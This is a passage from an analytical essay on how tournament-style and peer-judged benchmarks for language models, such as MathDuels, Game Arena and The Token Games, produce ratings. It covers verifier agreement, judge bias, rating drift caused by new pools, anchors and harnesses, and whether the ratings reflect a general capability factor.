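The arrival of several newcomers together is a partial exception. Their inflated abilities and deflated difficulties raise the predicted log-odds on one another's questions by 0.6, but the lenient judge raises the actual log-odds by only 0.3. This mismatch suggests that the judge's severity has changed, but it would also appear if the newcomers happened to write questions that were unusually hard for one another.

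### Two verifiers in MathDuels

The verifier in MathDuels is GPT-5.4 at high effort, which is also a contestant and the highest-rated solver. It decides whether a problem is well posed, then reads the solvers' reasoning and picks the right answer from the author's and the solvers' answers. To test how much the choice of verifier matters, Xu and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro repeat the verification of 414 problems. The two verifiers agreed on whether to exclude a problem 97.5% of the time. On the problems both kept, they agreed on the answer 99.4% of the time.

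The 97.5% agreement on exclusions is only slightly above what chance would produce, because exclusions were rare. The whole tournament excluded 11 of 570 problems, or 1.9%, and two verifiers that each excluded 1.9% of problems at random would agree about 96% of the time. The verifiers also disagreed on about ten problems, nearly as many as the whole tournament excluded.

The agreement on answers is much stronger evidence, because problems often have several candidate answers. The verifiers disagreed on only two problems. Xu and colleagues checked both by hand and found that each verifier had been wrong once. When they ran each verifier two more times and took the most common answer, both mistakes disappeared.

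But this procedure can find an error only if the verifiers disagree. Both read the same candidate answers and the same reasoning, so a persuasive wrong argument could mislead both, and repeated attempts would then repeat the mistake. If neither the author nor any solver found the right answer, neither verifier could choose it. And if every solver's answer matches the author's, the problem never reaches the verifiers, even if the answer is wrong. People could better check for shared errors by working through a random sample of the answers on which the verifiers agree. If 100 such answers contained no errors, the true error rate would probably be below 3%.

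### Models that mark one another

In some tournaments, the contestants mark each other's answers. In *League of LLMs*, each of eight models marks every answer except its own, using the question-setter's reference answer. Programming answers are marked from 0 to 100, and the judges differ greatly in severity. For programs by the same six models, DeepSeek-R1 gave an average mark of 62.7 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 80.8.

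The gap also varies by model. On average, Claude marked Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 did, but it marked Qwen2.5-Max 26.4 points higher. Gemini was near the top of the scale, which left less room for a difference. Even so, swapping these judges would change the distances between models as well as the average, so one severity term per judge wouldn't correct for it.

For mathematics, Guo and colleagues have judges rank the answers, with six points for first place, five for second, and so on, so that strict and lenient judges give the same total number of points. The disadvantage is that a model's points depend on which other models it competes against, so adding a weak model to the league would raise the scores of all the models ranked above it.

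Guo and colleagues also looked for favouritism. As judges, the three OpenAI models gave programs by other OpenAI models an average of 79.9 and programs by the other five models 70.9, a gap of 9.0 points. The OpenAI models may simply be better programmers, as the researchers note, and their table of marks allows a rough check. Judges from other companies gave the OpenAI programs 76.5 and the rest 69.5, a gap of 7.0 points, so only about two of the nine points look like favouritism.

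As evidence of stability, Guo and colleagues report a "Top-k consistency" of 70.7% for the top four models in mathematics, which they describe as the overlap between the top groups in five runs. But the figures seem to measure how much different judges agree about a single question. The consistency for the top six is 84.0%, which is almost exactly how much the judges' lists must overlap if judges who answered a question leave out their own answers, whatever they think of the others. On this reading, judges who ranked at random would score about 56% for the top four and 14% for the top one, so the reported 70.7% and 43.3% show real but moderate agreement.

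A more direct measure of stability is how much each model's score varied between runs. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviations ranged from 3.3 for o1 to 10.8 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude finished only five points behind DeepSeek-V3, so their order could easily have been reversed in a single run. Someone comparing two runs a month apart might mistake this variation for drift.

*Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a jury whose membership depends on the ratings. One model writes a question, and two others answer it, criticise each other and ask follow-up questions. The five highest-ranked models at the time, excluding the two contestants and other models from their families, then vote on the winner. Stronger models replace earlier jurors as they join, so the jury and the pool change together. The ratings can also influence themselves, because models with similar preferences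 could reach the top five and vote for others that share those preferences.

Two randomly chosen jurors agreed on 53% of verdicts before discussing them and 64% afterwards, close to the 67% for human judges on an earlier benchmark. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, rose from 0.16 to 0.27, which is still low. Some of the rise may be conformity, since jurors read one another's verdicts before voting again. Discussion also raised the rank correlation with human votes from 88.3% to 91.7%, but with nine models, correcting the order of two pairs of adjacent models in the ranking would raise it as much.

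Zhao and colleagues also checked whether a model benefits from writing the opening questions. GPT-4 won 80.0% of its debates against Claude 3 Haiku on its own questions and 76.9% on Haiku's. Who wrote the questions didn't change the winner in this very uneven match, but each set had only 30 questions, so an advantage of ten percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Judges without a consistent order

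Changing the judge can change ratings substantially even when the questions and answers stay the same. Kargi and Salinas give an example from Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a model judge compares each contestant's answers with a fixed baseline model's. Gemini 2.5's win rate was 79.0% with one judge and 49.1% with another, which moved it from second place to eighth. The published margins of error were only 2 to 2.5 percentage points because they covered random variation under one judge, not the effect of changing judges.

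Kargi and Salinas also warn that a new baseline can change the order if the judge's preferences aren't transitive. This could happen to a judge that compares answers on several criteria and prefers whichever is better on most of them:

| Criterion | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Completeness | C | A | B |

A beats B on accuracy and completeness, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and completeness. If B is the baseline, A wins and C loses. If the organisers replace B with A, C wins, although neither its answer nor the judge has changed.

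A judge that gives each answer one overall numerical mark, without seeing the other answer, can't produce a cycle on a single question, because numbers have an order. Counting wins over many questions can still produce a cycle if the models' order changes from question to question. The judges in Kargi and Salinas's experiments average their marks on six criteria, but they see both answers at once, so an answer's mark could still depend on the answer it is compared with.

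An organiser could test for this by having the judge compare every pair among three answers to the same question. Some cycles would appear by chance, since a judge choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of the trios. The organiser could repeat the comparisons to see whether the same cycles return.

### New opponents in Game Arena

Game Arena doesn't need a judge, because the rules of each game determine who won. Its expansion from 23 to 39 models therefore shows the effects of the pool, anchor and harness without that complication. Fifteen of the original models kept the same harness, and eight moved to a new one. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* gives ratings before and after, including these:

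| Model | Harness | 23-model pool | 39-model pool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Same | 310.6 | 283.6 | −27.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same | 247.0 | 248.2 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | 243.3 | 221.8 | −21.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Same | 62.2 | 81.4 | +19.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | New | 96.9 | 178.2 | +81.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | New | 45.6 | 146.9 | +101.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | New | 0.0 | 94.9 | +94.9 |

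Among the fifteen models with the same harness, only two of the 105 pairs changed order. Gemini 3.1 Pro overtook GPT-5.6 Sol, and o3 overtook Grok 4.5. The gaps between ratings were less stable. GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 248 points to 202, which lowers its expected score against that model from 81% to 76%. GPT-5.5's 95% intervals before and after the expansion don't overlap.

The anchor can't explain a change in the gap between two models, because it moves every rating by the same amount. If the results were additive, new opponents wouldn't change the gap either, apart from luck. GPT-5.5 therefore probably fell at least partly because a single rating fits the ten games poorly, which makes a rating depend on the opponents and the schedule. Luck in the original results may also have contributed. Pairs of old models played 2,081 more matches, and the results were closer to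 even than the original ratings had predicted. The opponents also changed because the eight models with new harnesses became stronger and the organisers dropped the results of their old versions.

The existing models kept exactly the same order when Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6 joined, but at least one moved five places when eight models joined around the time of the harness change.

### New questions in question-setting games

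A new model in a question-setting game adds questions as well as an opponent. Xu and colleagues compared problems written by the two newest entrants in MathDuels, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, with those written by the other 17 models. Of the newcomers' problems, 27.6% went unsolved by at least one of the three best earlier solvers (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.5), compared with 8.0% of the other models' problems.

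Xu and colleagues give the newcomers' total as 275 problems, but two authors with 30 problems each could supply at most 60. Either the comparison used a larger set than the main tournament or the total is a mistake. The difference is clear either way, since it is more than three standard errors even with 60 problems. The comparison slightly favours the newcomers, because the three earlier leaders don't attempt their own problems, but correcting for this would raise the 8.0% only to about 8.5%.

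It is harder to tell whether strong newcomers will generally write harder problems. Much of the effect may come from Gemini, whose author rating is 151 points above GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 is only 46 points above GPT-5.2, one of the earlier leaders.

MathDuels uses a Rasch fit, which estimates each problem's difficulty, so a solver isn't penalised for facing harder problems. If it rated solvers by their percentage of right answers, the earlier leaders would seem to get worse whenever harder problems arrived. The Rasch correction works only if the new problems are harder for every solver by about the same amount. If they happen to target a weakness of GPT-5.2, its rating will fall relative to the others.

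Questions can also change within a single match. In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia give both models the history of the duel, so a setter can adjust the difficulty of its puzzles to its opponent. A model that solves fewer puzzles towards the end of a duel may therefore be facing harder puzzles rather than getting worse at solving them.

The February edition had ten rounds instead of 14, so setters had less time to adapt, and this alone could have changed a model's rating between editions. Shorter duels would probably help models that forfeit when they attempt harder puzzles.

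### Moving the zero point

When Game Arena had 23 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the weakest, with a rating of 0. It then gained 94.9 points with its new harness, and GPT-6 Luna became the weakest. If the organisers had continued to set the lowest rating to 0, GPT-5.5 would now have 206 points instead of 284. Its rating would have fallen by 105 points, 78 of them only because the zero had moved.

The organisers avoided this by holding the average of the fifteen models with unchanged harnesses at its earlier value of 165.49. Individual models in the group can still rise or fall, but their changes must add up to zero. A group is also a steadier anchor than one model. If each model's estimate has an independent error of about 20 points, anchoring to a single model can shift the whole table by about 20 points, while anchoring to the average of fifteen would shift it by about five.

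*The Token Games* anchors its ratings to the model whose name comes first alphabetically, so adding a model could suddenly shift all the existing ratings. If Henniger and Poesia added Claude Fable 5.2 and kept this rule, Fable would replace Claude Haiku 4.5 as the anchor. If Fable were 600 points stronger than Haiku, every existing rating would drop by 600, though the gaps between them would stay the same.

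### A new harness for the same model

The largest changes in Game Arena came from a new harness. All eight models that received it gained between 21 and 101 points, with an average of 66. The fifteen unchanged models moved up or down by about ten points on average. The new opponents may also have affected the eight models, but they are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Claude Opus 4.8 had been 67 points behind GPT-5.2 and finished one point ahead. With the eight models included in the comparison, 34 of 253 pairs changed order, and at least one model moved eight places. A rating therefore applies to a model and its harness together. Game Arena accordingly treats a model with a new harness as a new entry and excludes the old version's matches from the current ratings.

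A question-setting game has the same problem, because a parser that rejects a correct answer over its formatting lowers the solver's rating and raises the setter's. Ratings can still change when a program checks the answers. Henniger and Poesia count a timeout or runtime error as a wrong answer, so a longer time limit or a new version of Python could turn a failed solution into a valid one.

### Keeping ratings comparable

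The simplest protection against drift is a frozen set of questions. In MathDuels, a new model could answer the stored questions while the old models answer only the new model's. The stored questions would link the old and new results without a full rerun. But models may learn published questions in training, which would make a new model look stronger than it is. The organisers could keep some questions private and compare the new model's results on both sets. If it does much better than older models on the published questions but not on the private ones, the published set needs replacing.

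Organisers should freeze the judge too. Kargi and Salinas point out that companies can withdraw a closed model or update it without notice. Organisers can keep a copy of an open-weight judge indefinitely, but it may eventually be too weak to follow the contestants' answers. When they have to replace a judge, the old and new judges should both mark the same sample of old answers.

This sample doesn't have to be very large. Suppose the new judge would raise the acceptance rate from 60% to 67%, the shift of 0.3 log-odds described above. If the marks for 9% of answers change from wrong to right and 2% change the other way, the shift is about 4.3 standard errors in a sample of 400 re-marked answers. Comparing 400 old answers with 400 different new ones of equal quality would give only about 2.1 standard errors. The sample should include strong and weak models, because the judges in *League of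 LLMs* disagreed far more about some contestants than others.

Calibration can help when judges differ in how far apart they place models. Kargi and Salinas convert the difference between two answers' scores into a probability of winning, instead of counting every higher score as a full win, so narrow preferences have less influence than decisive ones. On 55 models held out in turn, this reduced the average error to 17.9 Elo points relative to ratings from human votes. The conversion must be refitted for each new judge.

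Before switching every model to a new harness, the organisers could run several models on both the old and new versions against the same opponents. They should also avoid changing the judge or the anchor in the same release. Game Arena introduced its new harness at around the same time as eight new models, so its published ratings can't show exactly how many of Claude Opus 4.6's 101 points came from the software.

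## Whether the rating measures a single capability

A model's rating could mix several abilities, or reflect a skill that helps only in the game, even if the organisers keep the judge, the pool and the software fixed and the ratings put the models in a consistent order. The usual check is to compare the ratings with human-written benchmarks.

### Agreement with outside tests

Henniger and Poesia compared their ratings with Humanity's Last Exam and four other tests. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. ARC-AGI requires the model to infer the rule behind a few examples of coloured grids. SWE-Bench Pro consists of programming tasks from real software projects, and TextQuests uses old text adventure games. The table gives rank correlations for an earlier edition with ten models and for the current edition with 18, of which 13 to 17 had a score, depending on the test.

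| Test | Ten models: overall | Setting | Solving | 18 models: overall | Setting | Solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| ARC-AGI | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| TextQuests | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

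This is impressive for a tournament in which no human wrote a puzzle, but the pattern by role is much less reliable. With ten models, setting scores agreed better than solving scores with every test except SWE-Bench Pro. Henniger and Poesia suggested that solving needs specific coding skills, while setting needs more general creative reasoning. With 18 models, however, solving scores agreed better with every test except SWE-Bench Pro. The two halves of the table use different measures for the roles (share of rounds won in the first, separate Elo ratings in the second), and with so few models the gaps between roles could easily be due to chance.

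Scores from SepaRank, the game by Han and colleagues that rewards setters for spreading solvers' answers apart, agree even better with outside tests. They correlate at 0.94 with the models' average over a set of benchmarks, 0.91 with GPQA Diamond and 0.90 with Humanity's Last Exam. With 11 models, the 95% interval around 0.94 runs from roughly 0.8 to 0.98. The weakest agreement is in mathematics: 0.70 for AIME, a school competition, and 0.61 for GSM-Symbolic, a set of arithmetic word problems. The strongest, 0.95, is with Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. Writing divisive yes-or-no questions has no obvious connection to pronouns in particular, so both scores more likely reflect something that most benchmarks share.

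### The common factor in model scores

Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He explained this with a common factor, which he called general intelligence. Applied to models, the idea is that

x_ij = λ_j g_i + e_ij

Here x_ij is model i's standardised score on test j, g_i is the model's level on the common factor, λ_j is the test's loading, or how strongly it depends on that factor, and e_ij is the part of the score specific to that model on that test. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between tests j and k is λ_j λ_k, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 correlate at 0.72.

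Researchers often estimate the factor with the first principal component, the weighted combination of tests that captures the most variation between models. If every pair of K tests correlates at r, this component explains (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variance. For five tests that correlate at 0.71, that is 77%.

Han and colleagues found that a version of SepaRank in which models reasoned before answering correlates at 0.95 with the first common factor of their benchmarks. MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, also correlates at 0.95 and doesn't need a tournament, while Humanity's Last Exam correlates at 0.79.

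Other studies also find a strong common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a figure of almost 70%, with up to two further factors larger than chance would produce. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds one large component and a borderline second one. Models that are good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and mathematics score highly on the second.

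*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) offers the most thorough comparison, having tested six possible structures on results from more than 4,000 models. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers best, with an average error of 0.21. The error was only slightly higher with the separate factors alone (0.22) or the general factor alone (0.23). The correlations between benchmarks are stronger evidence for a general factor, because the structure without one fitted them clearly worse.

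Even a dominant factor needn't be a single ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes a statistical factor, which summarises correlations, from a causal one, which produces them. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that a common factor appears whenever tests draw on overlapping samples of many small skills. One could also appear because language models share much of their training text and bigger models tend to be better at everything.

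Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined how model size affects scores on 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of the scores that size predicts. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, with 72% of the variance the tasks shared, while Kearns's statistical model, which includes size, found two large factors, with 41% and 36%. Kearns attributes this difference to the removal of a stand-in for size. However, a version that left out size but rescaled the scores in the same way gave 41% and 37%, so the rescaling seems to have split the factor, and the number of "abilities" found in a set of scores depends partly on how the scores are scaled.

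### What a wide pool does to a correlation

Suppose a game rating and a benchmark both measure ability, and each adds an independent part of its own with a standard deviation of 1. If the models' abilities have standard deviation τ, the two measures correlate at

τ² / (τ² + 1)

The correlation between the two tests is 0.90 in a pool of very unequal models (τ = 3), 0.50 when τ = 1, and 0.20 when τ = 0.5. It falls because the models are more alike, even though neither test has become any worse. Statisticians call this restriction of range, and it means that a correlation depends on the pool as well as the tests.

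The pools are wide, with both GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 in *The Token Games* and both GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.5 in SepaRank. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, which can raise the correlation between tasks. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* makes this point about benchmarks that span several years. Across five benchmarks and 19 models, Krakauer found that the first component explained 90% of the variance, and 77% after removing each benchmark's trend over time. So newer models beating older ones inflates the common factor but doesn't fully explain it.

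Krakauer also reports that, on four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among later reasoning models. That would be an important change, but the later group has only four models. Four models allow at most three components, so the largest would usually have a large share even if the benchmarks were unrelated, and one unusual model could change that share substantially. Krakauer accepts that the data can't confirm a second factor.

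Among the five top-rated models in the current edition of *The Token Games*, the ratings' rank correlation, calculated from the published table, is only about 0.1 with Humanity's Last Exam and 0.3 with ARC-AGI. If two rankings of five models were unrelated, a correlation of 0.1 or more would occur nearly half the time, and only a perfect match would pass the usual test of significance. Swapping two neighbours in one ranking can change the figure by 0.4. For the top five in the ten-model edition, the correlations are 0.8 and 0.7. The low correlations don't show that the ratings fail near the top, but the headline correlations provide hardly any evidence about the order there.

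The overall correlation with Humanity's Last Exam is lower in the current edition (0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.26 to 0.91), probably in part because of forfeits. A narrower range can't explain the drop, because the new pool is wider. All ten models from the earlier edition also played in the current one. Ranking them by their current points balance, with the same exam scores as before, lowers their correlation from 0.87 to 0.61. Ranking them by how many of their puzzles stumped an opponent gives 0.84. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, which now forfeit more than half their puzzles, have fallen below Claude Haiku 4.5, although both scored much higher on the exam.

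### Why old tests can't validate a new scale

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks, with 0.68 for pairs from different categories and 0.79 for pairs from the same category. The overall correlations for *The Token Games*, from 0.69 to 0.84, are therefore roughly what any sensible new benchmark would get. At a correlation of 0.73, two benchmarks still rank nearly one in four pairs of models in opposite orders. Correlations this high are compatible with results like those in Game Arena, where the overall leader came last at one of the ten games.

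A more basic difficulty is that the old tests no longer separate the best models. In the scores that accompany the ten-model edition, the top three models on GPQA Diamond are within 2.7 percentage points of each other, or about five of its 198 questions. If GPQA's order for those three is due to luck, a better test should rank them differently, but so would a worse test, so a different ranking doesn't show which test is better. The high correlations come from the part of the range where GPQA still separated models, and a rating that matched GPQA perfectly would add no information.

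The old tests also rank models differently. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) points out that models that score higher on ARC-AGI aren't necessarily better on LMArena, so no single rating could match both rankings.

Even perfect agreement about the order of models would not explain the distances between them. As *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues, Elo's units are real, but they measure chances of winning and don't translate into anything beyond beating others. A 200-point lead therefore doesn't represent twice as much extra ability as a 100-point lead.

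### Three readings of the same rating

The correlations are compatible with at least three accounts of what the rating measures. It could be one general ability that helps a model both set and solve questions. It could be two correlated skills, one for each role. Or it could largely be skill at this particular game, which includes caution about one's own answers and a sense of what opponents will do. The accounts make different predictions:

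| Reading | New domain | More thinking time | New pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general ability | The order mostly carries over, even under new rules | Setting, solving and outside tests improve together | The order stays the same |
| Two role skills | Each role's order carries over, but the overall order depends on how the rules weight the roles | One role can improve much more than the other | Each role's order stays the same |
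| Skill at this game | The order carries over only if the rules do | The rating can change far more than outside tests do | The order depends on the opponents' habits |

A high correlation with an outside test can't rule out the second reading, that the rating combines two separate skills. The sum of two unrelated skills can give a perfectly consistent order, and it can also agree with a benchmark better than either skill does. Suppose skill at setting questions and skill at solving them were uncorrelated, had equal spread, and each correlated at 0.7 with some broad exam. Their sum would correlate with the exam at 1.4/√2, or 0.99, because the exam would itself be a mixture of the same two skills.

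The evidence on thinking time doesn't fit the first reading well. In *The Token Games*, GPT-5.5 has a rating of 1445 at its usual effort and 739 at low effort, a gap that corresponds to odds of nearly 60 to 1, yet its GPQA Diamond score hardly changes. Most of the gap comes from extra forfeits at low effort. The third reading predicts this pattern, although GPQA scores have little room left to rise. Getting one's own answer right is also useful outside the game, so some of the 706-point gap reflects a real ability that GPQA doesn't measure. MathDuels fits the second reading better, because extra effort there usually helped one role more than the other.

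The two editions of *The Token Games* provide a rough test of how the ratings change with a new pool. Among the ten models that played in both, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 kept the top three places in the same order, as the first reading predicts. Lower down, careful models moved up and careless ones moved down. Setters forfeited 28% of puzzles in the current edition, up from 16%, which helps a model like Haiku that gets most of its points from opponents' mistakes. Haiku would lose those points in a pool of setters that never gave a wrong answer. The duels were also longer in the current edition, so the pool wasn't the only change.

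Nobody has yet run the same models under the same rules in several unrelated domains. SepaRank comes closest. Its rankings from programs and from ordinary questions were highly correlated, which is evidence that its scores don't mainly measure programming. But the correlation could reflect skill at the game rather than general ability, because both versions reward a setter that misleads its opponents and a solver that predicts what the setter will commit to.

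The first reading seems right for large gaps. GPT-5.4 beats GPT-4o at puzzles and at nearly everything else, and better tactics alone are unlikely to explain that. For models close together in the table, the other two readings are at least as plausible, because a difference in caution can easily outweigh a small difference in ability.

### Evidence that would separate them

An organiser could run the game in several domains, such as mathematics, medicine and law, and record a setting score and a solving score for each model in each domain. If there is one general ability, all six scores should correlate about equally, apart from some extra agreement within a domain. If there are two role skills, setting scores in mathematics should correlate more strongly with setting scores in medicine than with solving scores in medicine. Adding an outside test from each domain would check the third reading,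 since a skill peculiar to the game would appear as a factor shared by the six game scores and absent from the three tests. The organiser should again record forfeit rates separately.

This needs many more models than any tournament has had. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats 100 models as the minimum for a valid factor analysis. Adding old, weak models would easily reach that number, but it would also widen the range of ability and make a general factor look stronger than it is among current models.

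Checking whether the ratings predict later tests needs fewer assumptions. The organisers could publish their ratings, wait for new benchmarks, and see whether the ratings improve a forecast based on the old ones. The improvement matters more than the ratings' correlation with the new scores. SepaRank's ratings correlate at 0.94 with the old benchmark average. If that average correlates at 0.85 with a new test, ratings that add no new information would still correlate with the test at about 0.94 × 0.85, or 0.80.

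The forecast should also cover models stronger than the ones used to fit it. Kearns did something similar, fitting each held-out task on the lowest 80% of scores and predicting the top 20%. Every method did worse on the top scores. Kearns's model had a lower average error there than a method based on principal components (1.16 compared with 1.47), but the difference was well within chance, which shows how hard it is to establish that one method predicts top scores better than another.

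The easiest check is to leave out part of the data and refit. *AGC-Bench* (2026), which measures creativity in 83 models, is a good template. Its single factor explained 81.5% of the variance across six domains and 81.4% with one domain removed. The factor also remained in 500 random subsets of 60 models, and after the variance that fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) could explain was removed. The last result hints that setting good questions might draw on something that reasoning tests don't measure, though AGC-Bench didn't test question-setting games.

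In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia recompute the outside correlations with any one model dropped, and the one for Humanity's Last Exam ranges from 0.61 to 0.78. A stricter test would drop each setter's puzzles from the other models' results, and the published counts allow a small version of this. Of the roughly 9,200 valid puzzles given to extra solvers, GPT-5.4 nano solved 330 more than Qwen3.8 27B. No single setter accounts for more than 56 of these, so nano stays ahead whichever setter we leave out. But if we keep only the four setters that stumped their opponents most often (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8), Qwen leads by 1,461 to 1,441, effectively a tie, so nano's advantage comes entirely from the easier setters' puzzles.
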